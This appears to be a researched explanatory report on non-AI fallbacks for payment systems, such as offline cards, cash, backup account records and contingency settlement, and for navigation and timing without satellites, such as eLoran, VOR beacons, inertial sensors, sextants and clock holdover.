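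The simplest replacement for an AI fraud model is a spending cap. Suppose thieves use 200 stolen cards a day at one bank and can take €1,000 from each before the owner notices. With no check, the bank loses €200,000 a day. If an AI model blocks 160 of the cards at the first attempt, the bank loses €40,000. If the bank instead caps spending on every card at €150 a day, it loses at most €30,000. But the cap also blocks larger honest purchases, such as a washing machine. If 5 per cent of a million cardholders want to spend more than €150 that day, the bank turns away 50,000 honest customers. Thieves will also learn the cap and use more cards. For transfers, a bank can let through payments to people the customer has paid before, such as a landlord, and hold the rest.

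If a bank's computers are down, the card network can approve purchases for it under rules the bank set beforehand. This is called stand-in processing. Since 2020, Visa has also offered a version in which an AI model predicts what the bank would have decided. A bank counting on stand-in processing during an AI outage should check which version it has.

Fixed limits are the first of seven fallbacks, which the table lists in order from the shop to the stock exchange.

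| Fallback | Capacity | Duration | Fraud exposure | What staff reconcile later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraud limits | Nearly all small payments | Weeks, until thieves adapt | Up to the cap on each stolen card | Disputed payments |
| Offline cards | Mainly food, medicine and fuel | About a week | Up to each card's offline limit | Purchases stored in terminals |
| Cash | Whatever is in wallets and tills | A few days without deliveries | Counterfeits and robbery | Shops' takings |
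| Separate account records | Basic payments for a bank's customers | Until the bank recovers | Spending against old balances | Every payment since the last copy |
| Bare-metal recovery | A bank's core services | Months, if necessary | Weaker monitoring at first | Old records against new ones |
| Contingency settlement | The most urgent payments between banks | Days | One forged instruction may be for millions | Banks' balances, then the queue |
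| Suspension of trading | None | Minutes to days | None from new trades | Open orders and unsettled trades |

### Paying by card without a connection

Since 1 July 2026, most Swedish adults have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a communications failure of up to seven days. To pay offline, a customer inserts their card and enters their PIN. The chip keeps a running total of the customer's offline purchases and approves the new one if the total stays within its limit. The terminal stores the purchase and sends it to the acquirer when the connection returns. The customer's bank then takes the money from their account.

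Under the agreement described in the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), card networks aim to let shops accept at least 2,000 kronor per offline purchase, at the issuing bank's risk. Banks aim to set the card chip's total offline limit high enough to cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. Shops aim to have terminals that can store seven days of payments and that always try to connect first, so that nobody can use offline mode to avoid a balance check.

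The offline function does not work for contactless payments or phones, and most people under 18 have cards without it. Banks are still updating or replacing older cards that have lower limits. Fuel can be bought offline only at staffed petrol stations, according to Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). Iceland has a similar scheme with a limit of 50,000 krónur per card, but cardholders must first activate the physical card by paying for something with it (Central Bank of Iceland, 2026). People who always pay by phone are the least likely to have done so, or to remember their PIN.

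Denmark has dealt with that problem by including phones in its offline payment scheme. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark* reports that adults can pay offline in most nationwide supermarket chains for at least a week, using Apple Pay and Google Pay as well as physical cards. An outage at the payment company Nets tested the scheme in May 2026, and Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) says many grocery customers did not notice. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the central bank helped launch the scheme and gives no count of failed payments.

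Offline card payments still need electricity. Denmark's largest supermarket chains say that a power cut would close their stores or shorten their opening hours, according to *Offline card payments as a payment contingency measure* (Kjemtrup, 2023).

### What an offline week could cost

Banks take a risk when they promise to pay without checking the balance. Their exposure is

cards in use × average offline spending per card × share never recovered

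Kjemtrup puts the average Dane's spending on food, medicine and fuel at about 100 kroner a day. Denmark has roughly 4.8 million adults. If each uses one card for seven days, they spend 700 kroner each and 3.36 billion kroner in total. The share never recovered has to be assumed, so the table shows results for three values. It also shows a worse case in which everyone spends 3,000 kroner, since many Danish cards have offline limits of a few thousand kroner.

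| Share never recovered | Loss at 700 kroner per card | Loss at 3,000 kroner per card |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.4 million kroner | 14 million kroner |
| 1% | 34 million kroner | 144 million kroner |
| 5% | 168 million kroner | 720 million kroner |

At 1 per cent and ordinary spending, the loss is about €4.5 million, or 7 kroner per adult, which is a small price for letting the whole country buy food for a week. The issuing bank typically bears all or part of the loss if the shop followed the card company's rules.

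The true share would probably rise with the length of the outage. If wages arrive late, more people spend money they do not have, and an offline terminal may accept a card that has been reported stolen. Danmarks Nationalbank also advises every household to keep at least two physical cards of different brands. This is good advice because one brand may fail, but a second card also raises the amount a dishonest customer can spend. If a shop's terminals lose their stored purchases before they reconnect, the shop may never be paid for them.

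### Cash

Cash can serve as a fallback because paying with it needs no connection and leaves nothing for the banks to reconcile, but in a network failure people mostly have only the cash already in their homes and pockets. A cash machine needs approval from the customer's bank, much as a card terminal does, and normally dispenses nothing if it cannot reach the bank.

Danish shoppers used cash for 9 per cent of payments in physical shops in 2025, down from 23 per cent in 2017. If every shopper switched to cash overnight, shops would handle about eleven times as many cash payments, but their tills hold only enough change for a normal day. Danmarks Nationalbank suggests keeping about 250 kroner in cash per person, which covers three days of average food spending at 70 kroner a day, plus a bit extra (*Questions regarding payment recommendations for citizens and businesses*). Sweden's Riksbank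 recommends 1,000 kronor per adult, and around eight in ten Swedes in its survey said they had some cash at home.

Cash is therefore a good supplement for a few days, particularly for people whose cards do not work offline. It cannot handle all payments for long unless banks and security vans keep moving notes from shops back to customers.

### Separate records of who owns what

Offline cards are enough only if the connection has failed but the banks' records are intact. If an attacker wipes or alters a bank's records, the bank can't tell how much money each customer has, so someone outside the bank must also hold a copy.

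In the United States, an industry body called Sheltered Harbor sets a standard for backing up account data. Each night a participating bank converts its customers' account data to a common format, encrypts it and stores it in a vault that its ordinary network cannot reach or change. If the bank cannot recover in time, another company loads the data onto a platform it has already prepared, which gives customers access to their balances and basic services. Without the common format, that company would have to learn the bank's software during the emergency.

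Finland built a public backup system in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Finland's experiences with sector-wide backup solutions* (Välimäki, 2023), a speech by central bank board member Tuomas Välimäki, describes its origins. Several Finnish banks ran their core systems abroad, Finland had no card network of its own, and its data connections ran mostly through undersea cables. Before the invasion, opponents had argued that Finland should secure the cables instead, and that each bank should be responsible only for keeping its own services running. The government sent parliament an urgent bill in late June, and the law took effect on 11 July.

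The Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments* explains that Finnish banks regularly send data on customers' accounts and debit cards to the Financial Stability Authority, a government agency. If a bank is out of service for days, the government can activate emergency accounts at the authority for that bank's customers. Customers can use these accounts to make domestic transfers, receive wages, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from certain machines, but they can't use credit cards. *Securing daily payments*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, puts the cost of setting up the system at €6.6 million and warns that moving the data may take a few days. The Bank of Finland runs a separate emergency system for payments between banks, which it can start without waiting for the government.

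Suppose the last copy, from midnight, shows that Anna has €1,000. She pays €600 in rent at ten in the morning, and her bank fails at three in the afternoon. Her emergency account starts at €1,000. If she spends €900 from it, she will be €500 overdrawn once her bank restores the missing rent payment. A daily spending limit would keep such errors small. Her bank can recover the rent payment from the landlord's bank, which has its own record. If the landlord uses the same bank, no other bank has a record, so payments within one bank are the hardest to rebuild.

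Denmark is planning its own version, which The Paypers' *Denmark Nationalbank builds backup bank for cyberattack scenarios* describes as a "dormant emergency bank" for long cyberattacks, including AI-driven ones. In 2025, the Bank of Finland Bulletin still called Finland's preparedness for day-to-day shopping payments weak, because cash was the only alternative to cards.

### Rebuilding a bank from bare metal

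An emergency account lets Anna buy food, but her bank has to be working again to handle her mortgage and her employer's payroll. In bare-metal recovery, staff start with computers that have nothing installed on them, not even an operating system. They install clean software from offline copies, rebuild the login system so that they can get in, load the most recent trustworthy records, and only then reconnect to the payment networks. This is a grade 2 fallback because the new machines share neither network nor logins with the old ones.

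A bank can restore account balances quickly. If it has 10 million accounts and stores the owner, account number and balance for each in a kilobyte, the list takes up 10 gigabytes and would fit on a phone. The bank's full records might fill 200 terabytes, which would take more than two days to copy at a gigabyte per second. A bank that has prepared the short list separately can offer basic payments long before it has restored everything else. Checking the software and the records will probably take longer than copying them.

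Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told bankers in Bangkok on 15 October 2026 that it was no longer enough to assume attackers would not get through. Cyprus Mail reports that she wants bare-metal options for core services "end-to-end across the financial system". Rebuilding one bank's systems helps little if the clearing system it connects to is still down.

Two days earlier, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine such plans but did not intend to make them compulsory. The ECB had given banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks, including better backups. One source said euro area banks also had to map where they and their suppliers use AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them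 in a controlled way. The source added that some banks still had significant gaps.

The same sources said that bare-metal recovery is expensive to build and maintain. A clean copy of the old software has the same security holes, so a bank that reconnects it without finding out how the attacker got in may lose it to the same attack. For smaller banks, a shared national system like Finland's looks like much better value. But it puts many banks' customer data in one place, where an attacker could steal it all, and it gives customers only basic services. The largest banks probably need both bare-metal recovery and a shared system, since companies cannot run for weeks on emergency accounts.

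DORA already requires European financial firms to restore backups on equipment separate from the failed system, so Breeden's proposal mainly adds rebuilding whole services and coordinating that work across firms.

### When the central bank's own system fails

On 27 February 2025, T2 stopped for about seven hours. The ECB blamed a hardware defect and ruled out foul play, according to Business Day's *Outage hits ECB's multitrillion-euro payment system* (2025). Banks kept adding payments to a queue, and the ECB postponed the day's deadlines by several hours. Reuters' *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025) reports that technicians first diagnosed the wrong problem, which prolonged the outage, and that thousands of households and traders faced delays.

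An emergency channel stayed open for "very critical payments", according to a Reuters report republished by the Philippine bank Metrobank. The ECB's contingency system, ECONS II, is separate from T2 and handles only a small number of payments, which staff process in order of urgency. These include payments into other settlement systems, where one missed payment could hold up many other banks. A single such payment can settle the net result of thousands of smaller ones, so the system supports more payments than it processes directly.

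*Operational matters* (Körner, 2026), a presentation by an ECB official, describes a live trial planned for 11 March 2026, from 9:00 to 15:00. Banks that the ECB classes as critical had to take part and were to settle real payments in euros and Danish kroner. The ECB would then transfer the balances back to the normal system. A trial with real money is better evidence than a simulation, but this one was planned to last six hours with everyone ready, unlike a sudden failure. After a real outage, banks would also have to work through a queue of payments, some of which might be out of date or duplicated.

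T2's later failures also had ordinary causes. In November 2025, engineers changed the format of a log to make it easier to read, and the change used so much computing power that T2 slowed for almost five hours. The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026) reports that one software update caused outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026.

Staff may not use a backup system even when they have one. When the Bank of England's settlement system failed for about nine hours on 20 October 2014, the Bank chose to repair it rather than switch to the backup it had ready, and stayed open into the evening to finish the day's payments.

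### Stopping the market

If prices or records become unreliable, an exchange can suspend trading. American stock exchanges already do this automatically for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and close for the rest of the day if it falls 20 per cent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they stayed closed for four trading days.

A halt can also be involuntary. On 1 October 2020, a storage device failed at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and the automatic switch to its backup did not work. Technicians could have restarted the system that day, but brokers had already sent in orders. A restart would have left brokers unsure which orders still counted, so the exchange stayed shut until the next morning.

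Suspending trading stops new mistakes but does not cancel old obligations. Someone who bought shares yesterday still has to pay for them, so clearing and settlement must keep running while the exchange is closed. Investors who need cash cannot sell, and funds may have to stop repaying their clients because they cannot value what they own. A halt is therefore most useful for a day or two while staff establish what has happened. (Trading also depends on precise time stamps, so a failure of clocks can force a halt as well.)

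Suppliers that process trades can fail while the exchange itself is open. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a Bank of England staff paper by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, cites two attacks from 2023. The first hit ION, a company that helps brokers process derivatives, and some brokers had to match their trades by hand. The American derivatives regulator could not publish its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks. The second hit the American brokerage of the Chinese bank ICBC. According to press reports at the time, the brokerage sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick, but it still urgently needed money from its parent because it temporarily owed another bank $9 billion.

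### How strong is the regulators' case?

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international group of financial authorities, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers before their meeting on 31 August 2026. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) says that AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

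He is particularly worried about suppliers that many firms share. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made the same point in May. According to City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis*, the IMF reasoned that large losses from an attack could make it hard for a bank to borrow and raise doubts about its solvency. It also said that reliance on a few platforms could spread the damage from a single weakness, and concluded that "defences will inevitably be breached". In October the IMF warned markets against complacency about several risks, including a cyberattack.

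These warnings are less independent than they look, because Breeden is Bailey's deputy and the central banks talk to each other. They are also much better evidence of how a crisis might happen than of how likely one is. An unnamed senior executive at a large European bank told Reuters they feared major damage within six months, but gave no reason. The G7 group was more cautious in September 2025, when it described AI as helping defenders as well as attackers and set no new requirements.

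But better recovery would be useful even if the worst forecasts are wrong. T2 has failed several times without any attacker, and a contingency channel helps whatever the cause. Bailey also warns in the letter that rushing to install security updates could itself cause failures, according to The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*. One faulty update caused two of T2's outages this summer, although nothing suggests that anyone rushed it.

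Regulators should soon have better evidence about how ready firms are. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In the meantime, the Bank has told firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

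### Faxes and the limits of paper

Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, has planned for an internet outage lasting several days. Its chief investment officer, Vincent Mortier, says in The Straits Times' *Faxes and analogue phones* that the company would use fax machines and possibly analogue phones, and is considering old Nokia mobiles. He expects a "very nasty market reaction" to such an outage, if markets could function at all. Some organisations did go back to telephones and faxes when Microsoft's Outlook email service failed in November 2026.

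A fund manager can do a lot by fax, because it might need to send only a few dozen large instructions in a day. The payment system handles far more. If a clerk took five minutes to read, enter and file each faxed payment, T2's 431,067 daily payments would take almost 36,000 hours of work. That would require more than 5,000 clerks working seven hours each, or more than 10,000 if a second person checked every entry. Handling only the most urgent 1 per cent of payments would take about 100 people, including those doing the second check. Paper-based contingency plans therefore have to begin with a list of the most important payments.

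The average T2 payment is worth about €4.5 million, so one forged fax could be very expensive. Banks faced the same risk of forgery when they sent payment orders by telex, a network of typewriters. The sender calculated a "test key" from the amount, the date and secret tables shared by the two banks, and the receiver repeated the calculation to check it. Banks could do this today with printed tables and a pocket calculator, but only if they had exchanged the tables beforehand.

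In 1968, when the New York Stock Exchange traded about 13 million shares a day, brokers fell so far behind on paper certificates and ledgers that the exchange closed every Wednesday for half the year to let them catch up. American markets now trade more than 10 billion shares a day, too many to handle manually. During a long outage, the realistic choice is to suspend most trading and use the available staff to settle trades already made.

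### Could a slow fallback start a run?

Välimäki describes how the effects of an attack that closed one Finnish bank might spread to others. The bank's own customers could not withdraw anything, and he is certain that some customers of other banks would panic and rush to withdraw cash. If cash machines hold enough for three normal days and withdrawals rise fivefold, they will be empty in about 14 hours. Customers who see an empty machine may then believe that their own bank is in trouble too. A central bank can lend money to a sound bank, but Välimäki points out that this does not repair the bank's computers.

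Bank runs can also happen without cash. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, mostly online. Finland's emergency accounts may take a few days to start, which is slow compared with a run like that.

Past outages suggest that people are calmer than Välimäki expects. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its accounts to new software that did not work properly, and as many as 1.9 million customers lost access, some for weeks. Many left TSB that year, but customers of other banks did not rush to withdraw their money. However, they knew the cause, and their own banks were working normally. An unexplained attack on several banks would be more frightening, and there is no good evidence on how people would react to one.

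It makes sense to give everyone a little money quickly before restoring full service to anyone. Offline cards can keep households supplied for about a week, which is longer than Finland expects it to take to move a bank's accounts. But if only one bank fails, the shop's connection still works, and a Swedish terminal will try to go online before using the card's chip to approve or decline the payment. Whether Anna can buy her groceries may then depend on the stand-in rules her bank agreed with the card network, so regulators should include the failure of a single large bank in their tests of offline payments.

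## Finding position and time without satellites or AI

Exchanges, power grids and mobile networks set their clocks by the same satellites that guide ships and aircraft. The four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are America's GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. None of them runs on AI, and a receiver finds its position by solving four equations, so a ship's position display would keep working if every AI model stopped.

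Once a position is known, transport depends on AI to steer self-driving cars, plan delivery routes and help manage air traffic. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun introducing an AI-enhanced traffic tool called SMART. If these models stopped, human drivers, dispatchers and traffic managers would have to take over, probably handling less traffic, and cars with nobody in them would have to pull over. Satellite signals are also easy to block or fake, a weakness older than the dependence on AI.

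### Four satellites, four unknowns

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and constantly broadcasts its position and the exact time. The receiver records when the signal arrives, calculates how long it travelled, and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. A GPS signal takes about 0.07 seconds to travel the roughly 20,000 kilometres to the ground.

With a perfect clock, a receiver could find its position from three such distances. But most receivers contain a cheap quartz clock. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a clock that is one microsecond fast makes every distance 300 metres too long. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and needs a fourth satellite to solve for it:

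ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is that satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. The receiver starts from a guess, calculates what the four distances would be from there, and adjusts the guess until they match the measurements. Outdoors, the position is usually accurate to within a few metres. The receiver also gets the time to well under a microsecond, which is why a telephone mast may have a satellite receiver even though it never moves.

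### Jamming and false signals

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver shows a false position or time. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) compares the strength of the satellites' signals to a couple of light bulbs. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres away can match the signal of a satellite 20,000 kilometres away with about a millionth of the satellite's power.

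The founder of the tracking site GPSWise told Hunt that about 900 flights a day suffer interference. Airlines reported 67 per cent more jamming incidents and 193 per cent more spoofing incidents to their trade association, IATA, in 2025 than in 2023 (Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*). Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, but its monthly count fell from 292 in December 2024 to 48 in December 2025 (Jauns.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā pērn pieaudzis par 55,6%*).

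The figures for ships are harder to interpret. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* cites Windward, a maritime intelligence company, which counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day and 124,235 affected vessels in the third quarter of 2026. Windward counted about 6,700 vessels in the last quarter of 2025. An eighteenfold rise in nine months is hard to believe, and the new figure exceeds the world's fleet of merchant ships over 100 tons, so the company has probably changed what it counts. Its count of incidents roughly halved after the first quarter of 2026, when the war with Iran began. Windward's *Top 6 Geopolitical Risks in Q1 2026* gives nearly a million incidents for that quarter, or about 11,000 a day. The average for the second quarter was 5,087 a day, almost the same as in the third. A count for one day and one region is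 easier to trust. India Shipping News' *GPS Jamming rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reports that jamming affected more than 1,650 ships there on 7 March.

*ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) explains that public maps of interference rely on what aircraft broadcast about themselves. Analysts can reach different totals for the same event. On the evening of 9 November 2026, something disrupted satellite signals around the Netherlands for about 20 minutes. GPSWise counted around 50 affected aircraft (IO+, *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands*, 2026). A second analysis, which also covered parts of Belgium, England and Germany, found about 80 (UA.News, *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*). Dutch air traffic control considers jamming the likely cause, and the data fit a transmitter on a ship in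 the North Sea, but nobody has established whose it was. Seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam reported trouble, and all landed safely using other systems.

Spoofing is more dangerous than jamming because the instruments still seem to work. A false position can set off a "pull up" warning in an aircraft at a safe height, and Hunt reports that pilots sometimes switch off the terrain alarm. The head of the international pilots' association fears that crews will stop trusting such warnings. False signals can also reach the aircraft's clocks and weather radar. Boeing fits some of its aircraft with a monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and where they occurred (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*).

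A crew can recognise a false position only by comparing it with another source, so the fallbacks below also serve as detection tools if the crew checks them before anything seems wrong. None of them needs AI. The accuracies in the table are typical values.

| Fallback | Accuracy | Coverage | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLoran | 10–20 metres near a prepared harbour, often 100 metres or more elsewhere | Over 1,000 km from each transmitter | Transmitters in China and South Korea, plans in Britain, no American service |
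| VOR radio beacons | 3–4 km at a distance of 100 km | Aircraft within line of sight | The FAA is keeping about 590 |
| R-Mode | About 10 metres by day, much worse at night | Coastal waters | Baltic test network |
| Inertial sensors | Errors grow by a kilometre or more an hour | Everywhere | Standard on airliners |
| Radar and landmarks | Tens to hundreds of metres | Near the coast | In daily use |
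| Sextant | 2–4 km | Anywhere with a clear sky and horizon | Taught, but little used |

### Transmitters on the ground

eLoran is a modern form of Loran, a radio system that navigators first used in the Second World War. Tall masts send out pulses at a frequency of about 100 kilohertz, and these low-frequency waves follow the curve of the Earth. The receiver compares the arrival times of pulses from at least three masts, which gives it two coordinates and its clock error, but no height. The signal is far stronger than a satellite's when it arrives, and an attacker would need a very large antenna to jam it over a wide area.

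The waves travel slightly more slowly over dry land than over the sea. An uncorrected delay of one microsecond makes the measured distance wrong by about 300 metres. Surveyors can map the delays in advance, and a reference station at a harbour can measure how they change from day to day. With these corrections, eLoran is accurate to 10 to 20 metres in some ports, but not along a whole coast.

Britain ran a trial eLoran service until the end of 2015. The service needed signals from abroad to fix a position, and the trial ended when France and Norway decided to close their transmitters. Britain kept one mast, at Anthorn in Cumbria, mainly to transmit time signals. In late 2025 the government announced £155 million for backup positioning and timing, including work on a new eLoran network.

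South Korea has had a more pressing reason to build one, because North Korea has repeatedly jammed GPS near the border since 2010. It has kept two old Loran stations, at Pohang and Gwangju, and added a transmitter at Incheon for trials in the Yellow Sea. China runs Loran stations along its coast and has been adding others in the west, linked to a national optical fibre network that distributes time. The United States switched its stations off in 2010. Eight years later, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS time but did not fund it. The department tested products from 11 companies in 2020 and concluded that the country would need a mixture of technologies, because no single one could replace GPS for every user.

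The European Union has no eLoran programme of its own and has put more effort into making satellite signals harder to fake. Since July 2025, Galileo has signed its navigation messages so that suitable receivers can reject forged ones. The signatures do not prevent jamming, and an attacker can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it a moment later.

PortNews cites a British government estimate that seven days without GNSS would cost ports £1.31 billion, shipping £183 million and fishing £8 million. Installing eLoran might prevent little of the ports' loss, because automated cranes and container tracking often need positions accurate to a metre or better, which eLoran cannot provide. There is a stronger case for using eLoran as a source of time, which requires only one transmitter if the user's location is known.

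R-Mode, short for ranging mode, is a cheaper option for ships because it uses radio beacons that already broadcast corrections for satellite receivers along many coasts. Engineers add steady tones to these broadcasts, and a ship's receiver works out its distance from the beacon using the phase of each tone. A test network in the Baltic region, built with EU funding, stretches from the German island of Heligoland to the Stockholm area. At night, the radio waves also reflect off the upper atmosphere, which makes the measurement less accurate. This is a serious fault because ships need the system most in the dark. Engineers are testing a second signal in the marine VHF band, which does not have this problem but has a shorter range.

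Aircraft have navigated by ground beacons for decades. A VOR (VHF omnidirectional range) beacon sends two signals. The phase of one is the same in every direction, while the phase of the other changes with the direction from the beacon. An aircraft due east of the beacon measures a phase difference of 90 degrees, which is its bearing from the beacon. An error of 2 degrees puts an aircraft 100 kilometres away off by 3.5 kilometres, which is accurate enough to follow a route but not to find a runway in fog.

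Many beacons have distance-measuring equipment beside them. The aircraft sends a pulse, and the equipment replies after a fixed 50 microseconds. If the reply arrives 450 microseconds after the pulse left, the signals spent 400 microseconds in the air, or 200 each way, so the beacon is 60 kilometres away. Airliners can combine distances from several beacons to fix their position to within a few hundred metres. For landing, an instrument landing system (ILS) guides the aircraft with radio beams from the airport.

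The FAA had 896 VOR beacons and plans to keep about 590 as a minimum network. An aircraft that loses GPS over the 48 contiguous states should be able to climb to 5,000 feet above the ground, receive a beacon, and reach an airport within 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) where it can land without GPS. The network is a good example of a minimum service level because the FAA designed it to get aircraft down safely, not to keep airlines on schedule.

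### Instruments that receive nothing

An inertial system cannot be jammed, because it receives no signals. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed, its gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. Unfortunately, it adds up the sensors' errors too. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by 50 millionths of g, the acceleration due to gravity. That is an error a of about 0.00049 metres per second squared, and after a time t of 10 minutes, or 600 seconds, the position is wrong by

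½·a·t² = ½ × 0.00049 × 600² ≈ 88 metres

The formula overstates the error on long journeys. It gives over 3 kilometres after an hour, but in this example the error never exceeds about 640 metres. As the calculated position drifts, the system's calculated direction of "down" drifts with it. A little of the Earth's gravity then registers as sideways acceleration, which pulls the calculated position back, so the error rises and falls in a cycle of about 84 minutes.

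A gyroscope that drifts by a hundredth of a degree an hour adds roughly 1.1 kilometres of position error every hour, since one degree on the Earth's surface is 111 kilometres. After six hours over the Atlantic, an airliner might be 7 kilometres from where its instruments show it. That is tolerable over the ocean, and the crew can correct it with ground beacons near the coast. But many aircraft blend inertial and satellite positions, so a false satellite signal can spoil both unless the crew or the computer can separate them.

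Ships can find their position with older methods, and on 1 October 2026 Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise them. PortNews lists radar, visual and celestial fixes, and dead reckoning. For a visual fix, the navigator takes compass bearings of two or more landmarks and draws them as lines on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. If a landmark is 10 kilometres away, a one-degree error in its bearing moves the line 175 metres. Radar can also fix a position in fog, and it can measure distance as well as direction.

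Out of sight of land, a navigator can use dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its course and speed, and the time elapsed. An unnoticed current of one knot will put the estimate off by 2 nautical miles after two hours, so the navigator needs to correct it from time to time. With a sextant, the navigator measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star at a known time. Each measurement places the ship somewhere on a large circle on the Earth's surface, and two or three circles cross at the ship's position. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves the circle by one nautical mile. The Earth turns that far in four seconds, so a decent wristwatch is accurate enough.

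These are grade 3 fallbacks if the ship carries printed charts and star tables. Britain's hydrographic office had planned to stop producing paper charts by the end of 2026 but has promised to continue until at least 2030. An officer can also plot a bearing by hand on an electronic chart, but only while the ship has power. Cloud can hide the stars for days, and officers who never use a sextant lose the skill.

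AI may offer another way to find position, by comparing camera images of the ground or coast with stored images. Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that militaries are building AI into weapons so that drones can navigate without radio links. A civil version could help when satellites fail, but it would not serve as a backup if AI failed.

### How long a clock can hold

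A bank or telephone mast doesn't move, so it needs only the time. When it loses the satellite signal, it relies on its own clock. Engineers call the period during which that clock stays accurate enough "holdover". If a clock starts out correct and runs fast or slow by a constant fraction f, the holdover for a permitted error E is E/f.

A clock that is off by one part in 10¹¹ gains or loses 0.86 microseconds a day. Most 5G networks send and receive on the same frequency in turns. Their masts must stay within 1.5 microseconds of a common time, or one mast will transmit while its neighbour is listening for phones. A clock drifting at that rate would reach the limit in just under 42 hours. European rules set looser limits for trading. High-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, and most other electronic trading has a limit of a millisecond.

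| Clock runs off by one part in | Drift per day | Time until 1.5 µs (5G) | Time until 100 µs (fast trading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ (ordinary quartz in a good housing) | 86 µs | 25 minutes | 28 hours |
| 10¹¹ (a rubidium atomic clock) | 0.86 µs | 42 hours | 116 days |
| 10¹² (a caesium atomic clock) | 0.086 µs | 17 days | 3 years |

The times in the 5G column are optimistic. Cables and equipment use up part of the 1.5 microseconds even in normal operation, and if they use half a microsecond, the rubidium clock lasts only 28 hours. Real clocks also change speed as they age or warm up. And if an attacker spoofed the time gradually before anyone noticed, the clock may have followed the false signal and would then start its holdover from the wrong time.

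Caesium clocks cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so it makes more sense for a telephone company to keep a few at central sites and send the time to its masts over optical fibre than to put one at every mast. An eLoran receiver can provide a second check because it doesn't depend on the fibre or the satellites, as long as the transmitter has its own atomic clocks. For a stock exchange, the rubidium clock already keeps accurate enough time through almost any plausible outage.

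### Reducing air traffic to what controllers can handle

Even when pilots know their own position, controllers still need to keep aircraft apart. With radar, they typically keep high-flying aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart. Without it, they can separate aircraft by time. Pilots report when they pass agreed points, controllers note the times on paper strips, and aircraft on the same route and at the same height fly at least about ten minutes apart. At 480 knots, ten minutes is 80 nautical miles, so the route can carry only about one-sixteenth of the traffic that radar would in principle allow. Controllers must therefore reduce traffic before relying on manual methods.

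They can do that quickly with a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off and overrides every other traffic measure (FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*). Because a ground stop is so restrictive, managers must first consider alternatives.

At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the network that carries radio and radar data for American air traffic controllers became unstable. The trouble affected 17 of the 22 regional centres that handle high-altitude traffic. The FAA stopped departures across the country until 8.15 p.m. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers and pilots landed them safely using the systems that still worked. Critical military, police and emergency flights continued. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,460 flights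 that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

Enough radio and radar kept working that controllers did not have to rely on the last-resort methods. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists backup and emergency frequencies, text messages and satellite links. Controllers in a tower that loses its radios can shine coloured lights at an aircraft, and the pilot replies by rocking the wings. Pilots who lose contact altogether follow published rules about which route and height to fly, so controllers can predict where they will go.

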